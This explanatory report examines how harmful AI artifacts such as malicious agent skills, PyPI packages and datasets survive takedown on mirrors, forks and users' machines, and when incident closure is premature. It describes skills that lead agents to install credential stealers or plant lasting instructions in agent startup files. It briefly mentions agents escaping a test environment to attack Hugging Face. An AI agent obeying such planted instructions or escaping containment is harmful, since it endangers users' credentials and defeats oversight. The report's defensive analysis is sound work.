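# Premature closure of AI incidents: how disclosed harms persist after takedown

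## AI artifacts and the places that copy them

When an AI system does harm, responders often remove the model, dataset or program responsible from the website that offered it, while copies elsewhere keep working. In early 2026, for example, the security company Trend Micro identified 39 malicious "skills" on ClawHub, the website that distributes skills for the AI agent OpenClaw. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent loads to perform a task. ClawHub had deleted all 39 malicious skills by the time Trend Micro wrote about them, but their code was still in ClawHub's public backup and on other skill sites.

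An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts on a computer, by running commands or editing files, instead of only answering questions. A malicious skill can therefore do real damage. Once the skill is gone from the website, people may close the incident, meaning they decide it needs no further work. Whether they should depends on what other copies exist and who, if anyone, maintains them.

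### Incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws before settling on the definitions that Perset and Aranda set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" causes harm, directly or indirectly. Four sorts of harm count:

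- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance, such as a near miss, that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so. "Use" includes misuse, deliberate or not, so the definition covers a thief who turns someone's agent against its owner. Harm can also arise before anyone deploys a system, as when a developer infringes copyright by training on proprietary material.

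Under these definitions, a malicious skill that nobody has installed is a hazard, and it becomes an incident when it steals its first password. After a takedown, each surviving copy is again a hazard. The definitions do not treat deletion as the end of an incident, and Perset and Aranda note that the harm from a serious incident can be prolonged. However, the OECD also runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news, and it attaches articles to an event for only four days, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Later articles are likely to be grouped as a separate event, so a surviving copy that harms someone a month later would tend to be counted as a new event.

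Other bodies define incidents differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and their own working definition counts near misses as incidents. Totals from two databases may therefore not be comparable. Ordinary malware that is hidden in a software library and steals an AI developer's passwords is a borderline case under the OECD's definition, because the AI system is the target and may play no part in the theft. Such malware is still worth studying alongside the clearer cases, because it moves through the same channels and reaches the machines on which people build and run AI.

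### Five kinds of artifact

An artifact is an AI component that one person can publish and another can download. The five kinds that matter most are packages, plugins, skills, datasets and models, and they do harm in different ways.

A software package is a bundle of code that programmers install instead of writing it themselves. Its code may run during installation or when another program calls it, often with the user's full access. A malicious package can copy passwords and access keys within seconds, and deleting the package does not undo the theft. Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP's Supply Chain Attacks* describes an April 2026 case in which attackers put malicious code into KICS, a code-checking tool from the security company Checkmarx, through several distribution channels at once. They then used stolen publishing credentials to hijack a package from the password manager Bitwarden.

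Plugins extend one particular host program, and the effect of a takedown depends on where they run. ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023, ran entirely on their providers' servers (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). The user's machine held no plugin code, so it needed no cleanup when OpenAI shut the mechanism down on April 9, 2024. OpenClaw's plugins are packages that people install, so they raise the same problems as any other package.

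Skills are the newest kind of AI artifact. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and its one required file, SKILL.md, consists of a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. According to Li and colleagues, an agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill. When a skill seems relevant to a request, the agent reads its full instructions. If those call for a script included with the skill, the agent runs it and sees only the output. The format does not separate trustworthy instructions from hostile ones or require a skill to stay within its stated purpose. Li and colleagues cite a skill presented as a GIF converter that downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless-looking output.

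The skills that Trend Micro found contained no malware themselves. The SKILL.md file listed a tool called "OpenClawCLI" that the user had to install first, and gave a web address. The page at that address contained a disguised command that downloaded a program, which displayed a fake password box and then collected documents, browser data and stored credentials. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had labelled the skill benign. The outcome depended partly on the language model driving the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped, while GPT-4o either installed the tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. In such a case, both the skill and the web page needed to be removed, but ClawHub controlled only the skill.

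A dataset is a collection of examples from which a model learns. It can harm people directly, for example if it contains their private photographs. It can also cause harm through the models that developers train on it, because false, biased or deliberately planted examples affect how those models behave. Deleting the dataset does not change models already trained on it.

A model artifact is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The harm usually comes from the model's output. Wei and Heim list explicit deepfakes and a $25.6 million fraud among the cases that general-purpose AI has contributed to. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for everyone, but people who have downloaded the weights can run the model on their own hardware indefinitely.

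### From publication to installed copy

Disclosure means telling the public, or people who can fix a problem with an artifact, that the problem exists. A takedown is the removal of an artifact from one place that distributes it. An advisory is a public notice of which artifact and versions are affected and what users should do. Any of the three can happen without the others, which matters once copies spread.

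An artifact's author has the original copy, which no registry can delete. For example, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* lists polymarket-traiding-bot (the misspelling is original), a malicious skill published on January 27, 2026, and its author keeps the original folder. Authors are also the most likely to hear of a takedown. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, publishers can receive an email when a scanner flags a version as malicious, and they can download the scan results and upload a corrected version. This helps honest developers deal with a false alarm or a hijacked account, but it also shows criminals what the scanner caught.

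The author publishes an artifact to a registry, a service where people can also install artifacts. PyPI and npm are registries for packages, Hugging Face is one for models and datasets, and ClawHub is one for skills and plugins. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* explains that each release creates a permanent version record, which the registry keeps with the files, a download count and the results of security scans. A skill's publisher can delete it, moderators can hide or delete it, and OpenClaw hides it automatically once more than three users have reported it. The registry's operator knows about a takedown because it carried it out. A deleted skill can be restored with OpenClaw's "undelete" command, and a hidden listing may remain visible to its owner.

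A mirror is a server that automatically copies a registry's contents and serves them itself, perhaps to speed up downloads or to supply a company's internal network. The mirror's operator holds these copies and is responsible for deleting them. Copying software that passes on deletions removes the artifact automatically after a takedown, but if the software passes on only additions, the artifact stays on the mirror, possibly without anyone noticing the takedown. ClawHub's backup, which an automated account fills, is similar to a mirror.

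Catalogues are websites or lists that help people find artifacts. Some only link to a registry's listing, and others also keep the files. A catalogue's maintainer can drop an entry but cannot remove the registry's copy. OpenClaw lets outside catalogues use ClawHub's data if they link back to the original listing, respect traffic limits and avoid implying endorsement. The conditions do not include dropping withdrawn skills, but some maintainers still exclude harmful ones. In February 2026, VoltAgent's *awesome openclaw skills* listed 3,002 of the 5,705 skills then on ClawHub, having left out 396 as malicious. It identified these from security audits that researchers had published, so it could not screen out malicious skills that the audits had missed.

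A fork is a copy of a code repository (a project's files and their history) under another account. The fork's owner controls it, and either the owner or the hosting company can delete it. Deleting the original does not delete its public forks. According to GitHub's *Forks*, when the owner of a public repository deletes it, an active public fork becomes the new "upstream", the repository from which the remaining forks descend. The fork's owner can carry on working and may have no reason to ask why the original was deleted. A fork also may not pick up later warnings. For example, *haosdent/skills*, a GitHub copy of ClawHub's backup, carries a notice that some of its skills may be malicious, but *oogdevs/skills*, a fork with a shorter history, has no such notice.

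Derivatives are artifacts made from other artifacts, such as a cropped dataset, a compressed model, or a model trained on a dataset. Whoever made a derivative can delete it, but would have to follow news about the original to learn of a takedown. The people who run the registry know about the takedown but have trouble finding derivatives, which can have new names and different file contents, so a search for the withdrawn artifact will miss them. Attackers also make derivatives. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign in which attackers cloned legitimate skills under similar names on skills.sh, a registry belonging to the cloud company Vercel, and later added credential-stealing code.

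The last place a copy can remain is the machine of a user who installed the artifact. ClawHub's command-line tool puts a skill in a local folder and, according to OpenClaw's documentation, records the version in a separate file. A user who hears that a skill is malicious can check that file for it. Someone who instead gave an agent a link to a GitHub repository, an alternative that VoltAgent's list offers, may have no such record. In either case, only the user or whoever administers the machine can be relied on to delete the copy. Li and colleagues found no mechanism in the skills framework for applying a revocation to installed copies.

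Changes to a skill take effect more easily because a user's approval attaches to the skill's identity, not to a particular version, so new content inherits the permission given to the old. The skills.sh attackers exploited this kind of trust. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that one family of skills gathered installs while still clean and turned malicious on July 11, 2026. Its install counter had passed 1.7 million by August 2, but this is a poor measure of the number of victims because it counts installs, not people, and includes installs from before July 11. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs had identified, but the researchers warned, according to TechRadar, that existing users still had to remove their installed copies by hand.

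Those users first need to learn about the problem, and a registry's advisories may not help. ClawHub reserves its advisories for flaws in ClawHub itself. OpenClaw's *Security* directs anyone who finds a vulnerability in a third-party skill to the skill's publisher, though it promises public disclosure where a platform failure let malicious content reach users. Even for users who learn about the problem, deleting the skill's folder may not be enough. A skill can write instructions into the files that an agent reads at the start of every session, and Li and colleagues point out that those instructions keep steering the agent after the skill is gone.

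## What it means to close an incident

Even on one computer, deleting a harmful artifact may not be enough to deal with it. For an incident as a whole, the word "resolved" is just as ambiguous. It can mean any of these:

1. The source no longer serves the artifact.
2. Other copies, such as those on mirrors and in forks, are gone.
3. Installed copies are gone from users' machines.
4. Someone has repaired the consequences, for example by replacing stolen passwords or retraining the models that learned from bad data.
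5. Someone has fixed the cause.

The 39 malicious skills that Trend Micro found on ClawHub were taken down there, but copies survived. Deleting those copies would not have removed the password-stealing program from computers where it had already run, and the stolen passwords would have remained unsafe even after the program was removed. Someone could also have uploaded a new skill that used the same trick.

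The most urgent item depends on the artifact, so responders do not have to follow the list in order. When credentials are stolen, replacing them comes first. The KICS attackers could have used stolen credentials to hijack Bitwarden's package even if every bad copy of KICS had been deleted. For a dataset of private photographs, dealing with the other copies is most urgent. Fixing the cause is the only item that guards against recurrence, meaning the same failure returning in a system that holds no copy of the original artifact.

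### A definition of premature closure

Closure is premature if foreseeable harm from the incident continues and nobody is assigned to deal with it.

Harm continues if people are still suffering it, or if something left over from the incident, such as a working copy or a stolen password, can still cause it. Harm is foreseeable if a responder could have expected it from what people knew at the time, so unforeseeable harm that appears later does not make the closure premature. A task is assigned only if a particular person or organisation knows about it, has accepted it and is able to do it, so a blog post advising users to check their machines does not assign that work to anyone.

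The condition about assignment makes the standard achievable. A registry cannot delete files from other people's computers, so it would never close a case if it had to wait for the last copy to disappear. It can reasonably close its own case once, for example, a security company has agreed to trace and warn the affected users.

Doctors first used the term "premature closure" for the error of accepting a diagnosis before verifying it, and so no longer considering the alternatives. A doctor might attribute a patient's chest pain to indigestion, for example, and never test the heart. Premature closure of an AI incident is a mistake about when to stop work rather than about the cause, because a company can understand what went wrong and still close the incident too early.

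Incident responders, like doctors, can stop looking too soon. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, advises teams to check other potential targets for signs of an attack, as well as the machines they already know about. It warns that if the search is superficial, the incident may "continue indefinitely on other targets" without the organisation's knowledge.

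People can mistake several other steps for closure. NIST uses "containment" to mean preventing an incident from expanding. It separates this from eradication, which includes deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and dealing with the weaknesses the attacker exploited. A takedown contains an incident at one source, while a recall is an attempt to retrieve or disable copies that people already have.

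Retraction is a public statement by authors or publishers that nobody should rely on a work. It warns people who see it, but they can still use a retracted dataset to train a model as well as before. Deprecation is a maintainer's advice to stop using an artifact, and the reason may be only that a newer version exists. The artifact usually stays available. Silent removal is a takedown without an explanation. Someone who finds a dead link cannot tell whether the artifact was dangerous or the project was abandoned, and people who hold copies have no reason to act. Any of these steps can be sensible during an incident without closing it.

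### Four hard cases

Installations can remain after a registry deletes a listing, as with the skills that Vercel and Microsoft removed in 2026. Further harm is then foreseeable, so closing the incident is premature unless someone has taken on the job of reaching the users who installed the artifact. The registry may have no way to contact them, in which case nobody can take on that job in full. Under the definition, the incident then stays open, even if the only useful work left is to keep a warning online and look into new reports. This is a drawback of the definition, though a small one per incident.

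In another case, copies remain but the server they call is offline. The ClawHub skills sent users to a web page for the malware, so a surviving copy does little without that page. Whether it stays harmless depends on who controls the address. If the police have seized it for good, closure is reasonable. If a hosting company has only suspended the account, somebody needs to watch the address, because every old copy would work again if the attacker put the page back or someone else registered the address after it lapsed. Shutting down the server also doesn't help people whose passwords the attacker already has.

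A retracted dataset with no identified victim is harder to judge. People whose private photographs are in a dataset may not know it, but the OECD's definition counts a violation of their rights as harm whether or not anyone can name them. That harm continues while copies circulate. If a dataset was retracted because some bird pictures had the wrong labels, publishing the retraction is enough to close the matter. Mislabelled medical scans fall between these cases, since a model trained on them could misdiagnose patients whom nobody would connect with the dataset. The responder would have to find out who used the scans before deciding whether harm is foreseeable.

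If few users install a fix, the incident continues after its release. Users who have not updated still run the faulty version, and the announcement of the fix may help attackers find the fault. The developer is tempted to close the incident on the release date because it controls the release, but this is premature unless someone is tracking how many users have updated and prompting the rest.

Some people will never update, and the definition sets no minimum size for "harm", so a single forgotten laptop could keep an incident open indefinitely. Someone has to choose a threshold for each incident, and a company whose reputation suffers while the incident is open has a reason to choose a lenient one.

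### What official rules require before closure

Official rules cover reporting an incident in much more detail than closing it. The four texts that matter most to AI developers are NIST's guidance, the incident rules in the EU's AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and California's SB 53. Only the Code of Practice sets a deadline for a final report. None of the four requires a developer to track down copies that other people hold.

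The third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, published in April 2025, recommends steps that any organisation can adopt now. Before putting a restored system back into use, a team should check it for signs of compromise and remedy the root causes. The team should then declare the end of recovery "based on criteria" and complete its documentation, including a report on the incident, the response and the lessons learned. The guidance leaves the criteria to each organisation and sets no deadline for the report.

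NIST's guidance covers the consequences and cause of an incident quite well, but only inside one organisation. It recommends identifying all affected machines and services "within the organization". A software company could follow that advice fully, clean its own computers and declare recovery complete while a mirror still served its infected package. The guidance does recommend notifying affected third parties where laws or contracts require it, but treats most sharing of threat information as voluntary.

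Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some that employers use in hiring, to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, and the complete one has no deadline. These rules are from the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which gives the text as amended to July 27, 2026.

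After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Article 73 does not define when that work is finished. To preserve evidence, the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report. These measures come from the EU's general product rules and can include a recall, so an authority may be able to act on systems that customers already have, even though Article 73 does not require the provider to trace copies.

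The rule's emphasis on first reports fits its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the rule as a way to warn authorities early about harmful patterns and to hold providers accountable. Early warning depends more on prompt reports than on a clear end to each incident.

It is uncertain whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the main obligations for one large group of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those obligations, but the postponed part contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and a duty on providers of high-risk systems is hard to enforce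 before those rules apply.

The position is clearer for general-purpose models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Models on the market before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

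The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers providers a voluntary way to meet these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company that has signed the Code sends a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company must also follow the news, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. It might learn of a surviving copy this way.

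The timetable does not specify which kind of resolution starts the 60 days, and that choice matters more than the length of the deadline. If a company counts from the takedown, it can stop its updates every four weeks and send its final report while users are still running the artifact. If it counts from the repair of the consequences, the updates might continue for months.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared it with laws from New York and Illinois that define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

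Arnold and Llerena doubted that this covered the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Even when a developer must report, these laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to say, among other things, whether any of the harm was ongoing. SB 53 sets no test for whether an incident is resolved and requires no final report, so a developer can comply without addressing that question.

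### Unconfirmed harm and separate assessments

A rule that waits for confirmed harm works poorly for surviving copies, because the people who know about a copy seldom see its victims. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined this problem at the start of an incident, when someone decides whether to pass it to a higher authority. They drew up eight criteria for when an AI incident needs international attention and applied them to ten documented incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither. The method worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI played a clear part, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign.

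Harm is hard to confirm because different people see the cause and the effect. A developer may discover that someone has stolen a model's weights but not see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues note that under SB 53, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. They contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

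One of the ten cases involved Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was only 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but criminals who found the same opening could have raised it to 4 or 5. The case received an alert because one of the eight criteria covers near misses. It would have been excluded under a rule that counted only severe harm already done.

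Assessing incidents one at a time also hides harm. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people per hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the millions of images together reach 4 or 5. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining incidents.

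The same thing could happen if a malicious package survived on 50 mirrors and thieves used each copy to steal from a few people. Each theft would look minor, and nobody would have grounds to reopen the original incident. The OECD monitor's four-day limit on grouping news articles makes this more likely.

The study's evidence is suggestive but not strong. It covers only ten incidents, the team tested criteria of its own design, and other assessors might have scored the cases differently. The study is also inconsistent about severity. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok case escalated because its combined severity was high enough, but also that it did not reach level 4 in any single category under the scale's quantified descriptions. Their argument about confirmed harm depends less on the scoring, because it follows largely from the wording of the laws.

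They also describe harms for which closure makes little sense. In "standing conditions", their term for cases such as psychological harm from conversations with chatbots, many people suffer low-level harm with no clear beginning and no point of resolution. They propose monitoring the rate of harm and responding when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This could also suit a widely copied artifact late in its residual period (the time from its discovery to its last recorded download), when someone might only need to check whether downloads were increasing again.

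### What organisations do in public

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive count of responses to AI incidents. The team took 9,705 entries, each with one news article, from three incident databases and used a language model to extract what people reportedly did after the incident. The model found no response for 2,803 entries (29 percent). The team classified almost all the rest (6,893) under 32 types of response.

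Investigations were the most common type of response, appearing in 30 to 43 percent of the classified entries, depending on the database. Between 34 and 45 percent included action by courts, police, regulators or legislators. Only 20 to 25 percent included a restriction on the AI system or its use, such as switching off a feature or withdrawing a model. Public denial or avoidance appeared in 3 to 4 percent, which is probably an undercount, because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news.

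Such figures don't measure how often organisations close incidents prematurely. For each incident, Popchanovska and colleagues used only the first article linked in the database. An article published soon after a takedown cannot report whether copies were still circulating a month later. Lawsuits also attract more coverage than engineering work, so the count probably understates internal fixes. The labels cover both completed and promised actions, and the team did not check whether the promised actions took place or worked.

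Some cases show why a restriction is a poor sign that an incident is closed. The technology site CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after errors in many of them, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. It restored the service that spring after remedying several violations, while the authority's investigation continued. Another case, in which ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as a murderer, was labeled a restriction only because an article about it also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool.

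Detailed public explanations from the companies responsible are much rarer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, one of the three databases that Popchanovska and colleagues later used. Editors had tagged responses to only 48 of the incidents, and most of those tags marked something other than an official response, such as a victim's reaction or a quotation obtained by a journalist. The number is low partly because the standard was stricter. An official response had to be a direct public acknowledgement by the developer or the organisation using the system.

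Only five reports met that standard. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. The organisations responsible said they intended to learn from what had happened, but Richards and colleagues found that they did not explain what they were learning or what they would do differently. An outsider could not have used these statements to check whether anyone had fixed the cause.

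## Package takedowns, mirrors and automatic rebuilds

Packages provide the best evidence of how copies outlast a takedown, because researchers have searched mirrors for malware that a registry had deleted. Most of this research concerns PyPI, the main registry for Python, which is the language used for much AI software.

### Why additions spread and deletions may not

Some mirrors pass on only additions and others pass on deletions too, and two formulas make the difference exact. Let R(t) be the set of files on the registry at time t, and M(t) the set of files on the mirror just before it copies. A mirror that only adds files follows the rule

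M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ R(t)

so it keeps everything it had and adds whatever is new. A mirror that reproduces the source follows the rule

M(t+1) = R(t)

If a mirror only adds packages, a malicious package that is on the registry during a single round of copying stays on the mirror until someone deletes it. Some mirroring software can also remove packages that have been deleted from the registry. Pulp, for example, offers an "additive" policy and two "mirror" policies (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package manager mirroring*).

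Bandersnatch, the standard tool for copying PyPI, does not delete packages by default. A user who wanted to keep removed packages for a research dataset was told on bandersnatch's issue tracker that the tool deletes nothing unless the operator runs a separate "verify" command. The developers intended this behaviour. In 2016, according to the changelog, they fixed a bug that had caused non-deleting mirrors to drop packages that PyPI had fully removed.

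Keeping deleted packages is often useful. If an author withdraws a harmless package that other people's programs need, a mirror that copies the deletion will break those programs. StableBuild, a service Python developers discussed in *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions*, keeps daily snapshots of PyPI so that its customers can still install deleted packages. However, the mirroring software treats withdrawn malicious packages the same way as harmless ones.

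Cleaning a mirror also takes much more work than filling it. Bandersnatch's instructions give a sample schedule for mirrors to check for new files every two minutes, but label the commands for verifying and deleting "dangerous". In bandersnatch's *High memory usage for verify --delete due to deletion occurring at end*, an operator describes a mirror that had never been cleaned and had grown to about 25 terabytes. The clean-up ran out of memory on a machine with 8 gigabytes, and when it succeeded on a larger machine, less than 9.5 terabytes remained. Another user's clean-up ran for seven days before the operating system stopped it for using too much memory.

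One operator's logs show that its mirror copied a backdoored package, tohoku-tus-iot-automation, on March 6. By March 7, the mirroring tool bandersnatch had detected that PyPI had removed the package. The mirror's copy remained until March 18, when staff came across it while troubleshooting and deleted it by hand.

A leftover file is less dangerous if installers cannot find it. In bandersnatch's *Packages are not automatically deleted + delete CLI bugs*, a maintainer argued that the tool rewrites the mirror's index correctly, so pip, the usual Python installer, cannot find a deleted version and the file only wastes disk space. The operator who raised the issue objected that people could still download the file. Another example in the discussion was torchtriton, a package associated with the machine-learning library PyTorch, which stayed on a mirror after PyPI had deleted it. The maintainer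 had no plans to automate deletion, which would have required PyPI to supply more information or mirrors to store packages differently. bandersnatch's *Releases* lists no such feature up to version 7.1.0 (February 2026), but the tool has since reached version 8.3.0, according to pepy.tech's *bandersnatch*.

### The chance of copying a short-lived package

Suppose a malicious package is live for three hours and a mirror copies the registry once a day, at a time unrelated to the upload. The chance that the mirror captures the package is 3/24, or 12.5 percent. A mirror that copies the registry every hour is certain to capture the package. In general, if a package is live for L hours and a mirror copies the registry every T hours, the chance of capture is L/T, or 1 if L is at least T.

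A fast takedown usually protects the users of any one daily mirror, but it is much less likely to keep the package off every mirror. If 14 daily mirrors copy at independent times and each has a 12.5 percent chance of capturing the package, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.875^14, or about 85 percent.

Copying more often makes both kinds of mirror more likely to capture the package, but it shortens the exposure only on a mirror that also copies the source's deletions. Such a mirror drops the package within an hour of the takedown if it copies hourly. If it copies daily and captured the package, it would keep the package for 21 to 24 hours after the takedown. A mirror that only adds packages would keep it indefinitely.

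Many companies instead use a pull-through cache, which stores a package the first time someone inside the company requests it. Copying then doesn't depend on a schedule, and a popular package is likely to be stored quickly. Nesbitt is developing a cache with a "cooldown", which holds back each new version for a set period. In the example above, a one-day cooldown would keep the malicious package out but would also delay urgent security fixes by a day.

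### Counts of malware on PyPI mirrors

The largest published search is now several years old. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, looked for 2,035 malicious packages on 14 mirrors. All but 37 packages were on at least one of them, but the numbers varied enormously:

| Mirror | Location | Malicious packages | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
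| Tsinghua University | China | 1,661 | 81.62% |
| Beijing Foreign Studies University (BFSU) | China | 1,638 | 80.49% |
| Tencent | China | 1,362 | 66.93% |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | China | 450 | 22.11% |
| Douban | China | 369 | 18.13% |
| Kakao | South Korea | 224 | 11.01% |
| Huawei | China | 88 | 4.32% |
| Unnamed server | Hong Kong | 71 | 3.49% |
| NetEase | China | 53 | 2.60% |
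| RStudio | United States | 31 | 1.52% |
| Padjadjaran University | Indonesia | 7 | 0.34% |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 5 | 0.25% |
| Unnamed server | United States | 4 | 0.20% |
| Unnamed server | United States | 2 | 0.10% |

The way the researchers compiled their list inflates the highest figures. When PyPI no longer had a malicious package, they tried to download it from the Tsinghua, Tencent, Alibaba and Douban mirrors, so the list over-represents packages that survived on at least one of them. This bias cannot explain the whole pattern, since Alibaba's mirror, also one of the four, held only five of the packages. The operators' choices about copying and cleaning probably account for much of the difference. The study also reports the worst case inconsistently, giving Tsinghua's rate as 89 percent in its introduction.

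Several of the same researchers searched again in 2024. *PackageIntel* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found 781 malicious packages on Tsinghua's mirror, 168 on Tencent's, 53 on Douban's, 9 on BFSU's and 1 on Alibaba's. It gives the total as over 1,000 packages, but the five counts add up to 1,012 and some packages were on two or three mirrors, so there were fewer than 1,012 distinct packages.

All five counts were lower than in 2023, and Tsinghua's had fallen by more than half. The two searches used different lists, so the drop does not show that the mirrors had become cleaner. The first list came partly from the mirrors themselves. The second came from a new database of malware reports, which covered 8,554 PyPI packages, and the paper does not state how many of them the team looked for on each mirror. Some of the newer packages may have been live too briefly for a mirror to copy. A fair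 comparison would check the same list on the same mirrors at both dates.

*RQ5 availability*, a later results page from the project, reports more than 2,000 malicious packages on the Tsinghua, Tencent, Douban and BFSU mirrors. This total combines scans dated April 1, 2024 and January 5, 2025, so it isn't evidence of a rise. The page also notes that BFSU's mirror redirects to Tsinghua's, and Douban's to Tencent's, so the four are not independent. When the redirects began is unclear. If BFSU had been sending every request to Tsinghua during the 2024 search, the two counts should have matched, but they were 9 and 781.

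The same page includes replies from two of the operators. Tsinghua's team said that most of the listed packages no longer existed on PyPI, but the synchronisation mechanism had kept the mirror from deleting them. It was now removing them in batches with other tools. It also complained that some of the reported addresses belonged to Tencent. Tencent cleaned its mirror and asked for a way to get an up-to-date list automatically. Both operators were willing to act once told, but Guo and colleagues found that mirrors received no formal notice when PyPI removed a package.

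### How long downloads continue

The 2023 study also measured how long people or machines kept downloading malware after it was discovered. Using download records for 861 packages, Guo and colleagues compared each package's residual period (discovery to last recorded download) with its incubation period (release to discovery).

The residual period was longer than the incubation period for 622 of the 861 packages, or 72.2 percent (the paper gives 72.34 percent). The incubation period lasted more than two months for 28 percent of the packages, and the residual period lasted that long for 40 percent. During the residual period, 31 percent of the packages were downloaded more than 100 times. One of them, colorwed, was downloaded 1,605 times after its discovery.

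The earlier study got its 72 percent figure by comparing two lengths of time. *PackageIntel* cites it as showing that up to 72.4 percent of malicious packages remain on mirrors after public reports, which is a different measure. A package discovered within an hour and downloaded once more the next day would count among the 622 even if no mirror held it.

Later downloads cannot be counted as infections, either, because security scanners and researchers download known malware to study it, and mirrors download whatever is new. Across all the downloads in the study, before and after discovery, mirroring software accounted for 5 percent and requests, a general-purpose Python library, for another 13.58 percent. Programmers commonly use requests in scripts, so many of those downloads were probably automated. The remaining 81.42 percent came through pip, but pip can also run inside an automated test,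 and the records do not show whether the code ever ran on a real user's machine.

The records may also miss some victims, because PyPI's logs would not show a download that a mirror supplied from its own disk. The residual period therefore suggests that interest in a package continued after its discovery, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people the package harmed.

### PyPI's quarantine signal

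PyPI now publishes part of what Tencent asked for. In August 2025 it began giving each project a status that installers and mirrors can read automatically (PyPI, 2025). The status "quarantined" means that a project is generally unsafe to use, for example because of malware. *PEP 792* (Woodruff and Tuesca, 2025), the standard behind these statuses, forbids a registry from offering any of a quarantined project's files for download, and the project's index page has no download links.

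Quarantine is stronger than "yanking", an older measure that marks a release so that installers skip it. Users can still install a yanked release by requesting its exact version, whereas PyPI (2024) designed quarantine to prevent installation altogether. An administrator can lift a quarantine if the alarm was false.

The standard does not require mirrors to delete what they have already copied. PyPA's *Project Status Markers*, the current version of the rules, places the duties on the registry that hosts the project. The *Announcement* to Python developers told mirror operators only that they "may want to propagate these statuses" to their own users. This caution is reasonable because quarantine is potentially temporary, as one participant in the online discussion of *PEP 792* pointed out. A mirror could hide the files at once and wait for PyPI's final decision before deleting them.

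A more serious weakness is that the status disappears if PyPI deletes the whole project, because no page is left to carry it. A mirror then cannot distinguish the removal from an author deleting a harmless package. PyPI also did not publish reasons alongside the statuses when it introduced them.

### A malicious package rebuilt for Java

A package can also spread to a different registry under a new name, as happened in November 2025 during an outbreak of Shai-Hulud. This worm, or self-replicating program, had first struck npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, that September. It steals passwords and access keys from a developer's machine. If it finds a key for publishing on npm, it adds itself to that developer's other packages and releases new versions, which infect developers who install them. The November wave compromised more than 830 npm packages (The Hacker News, 2025).

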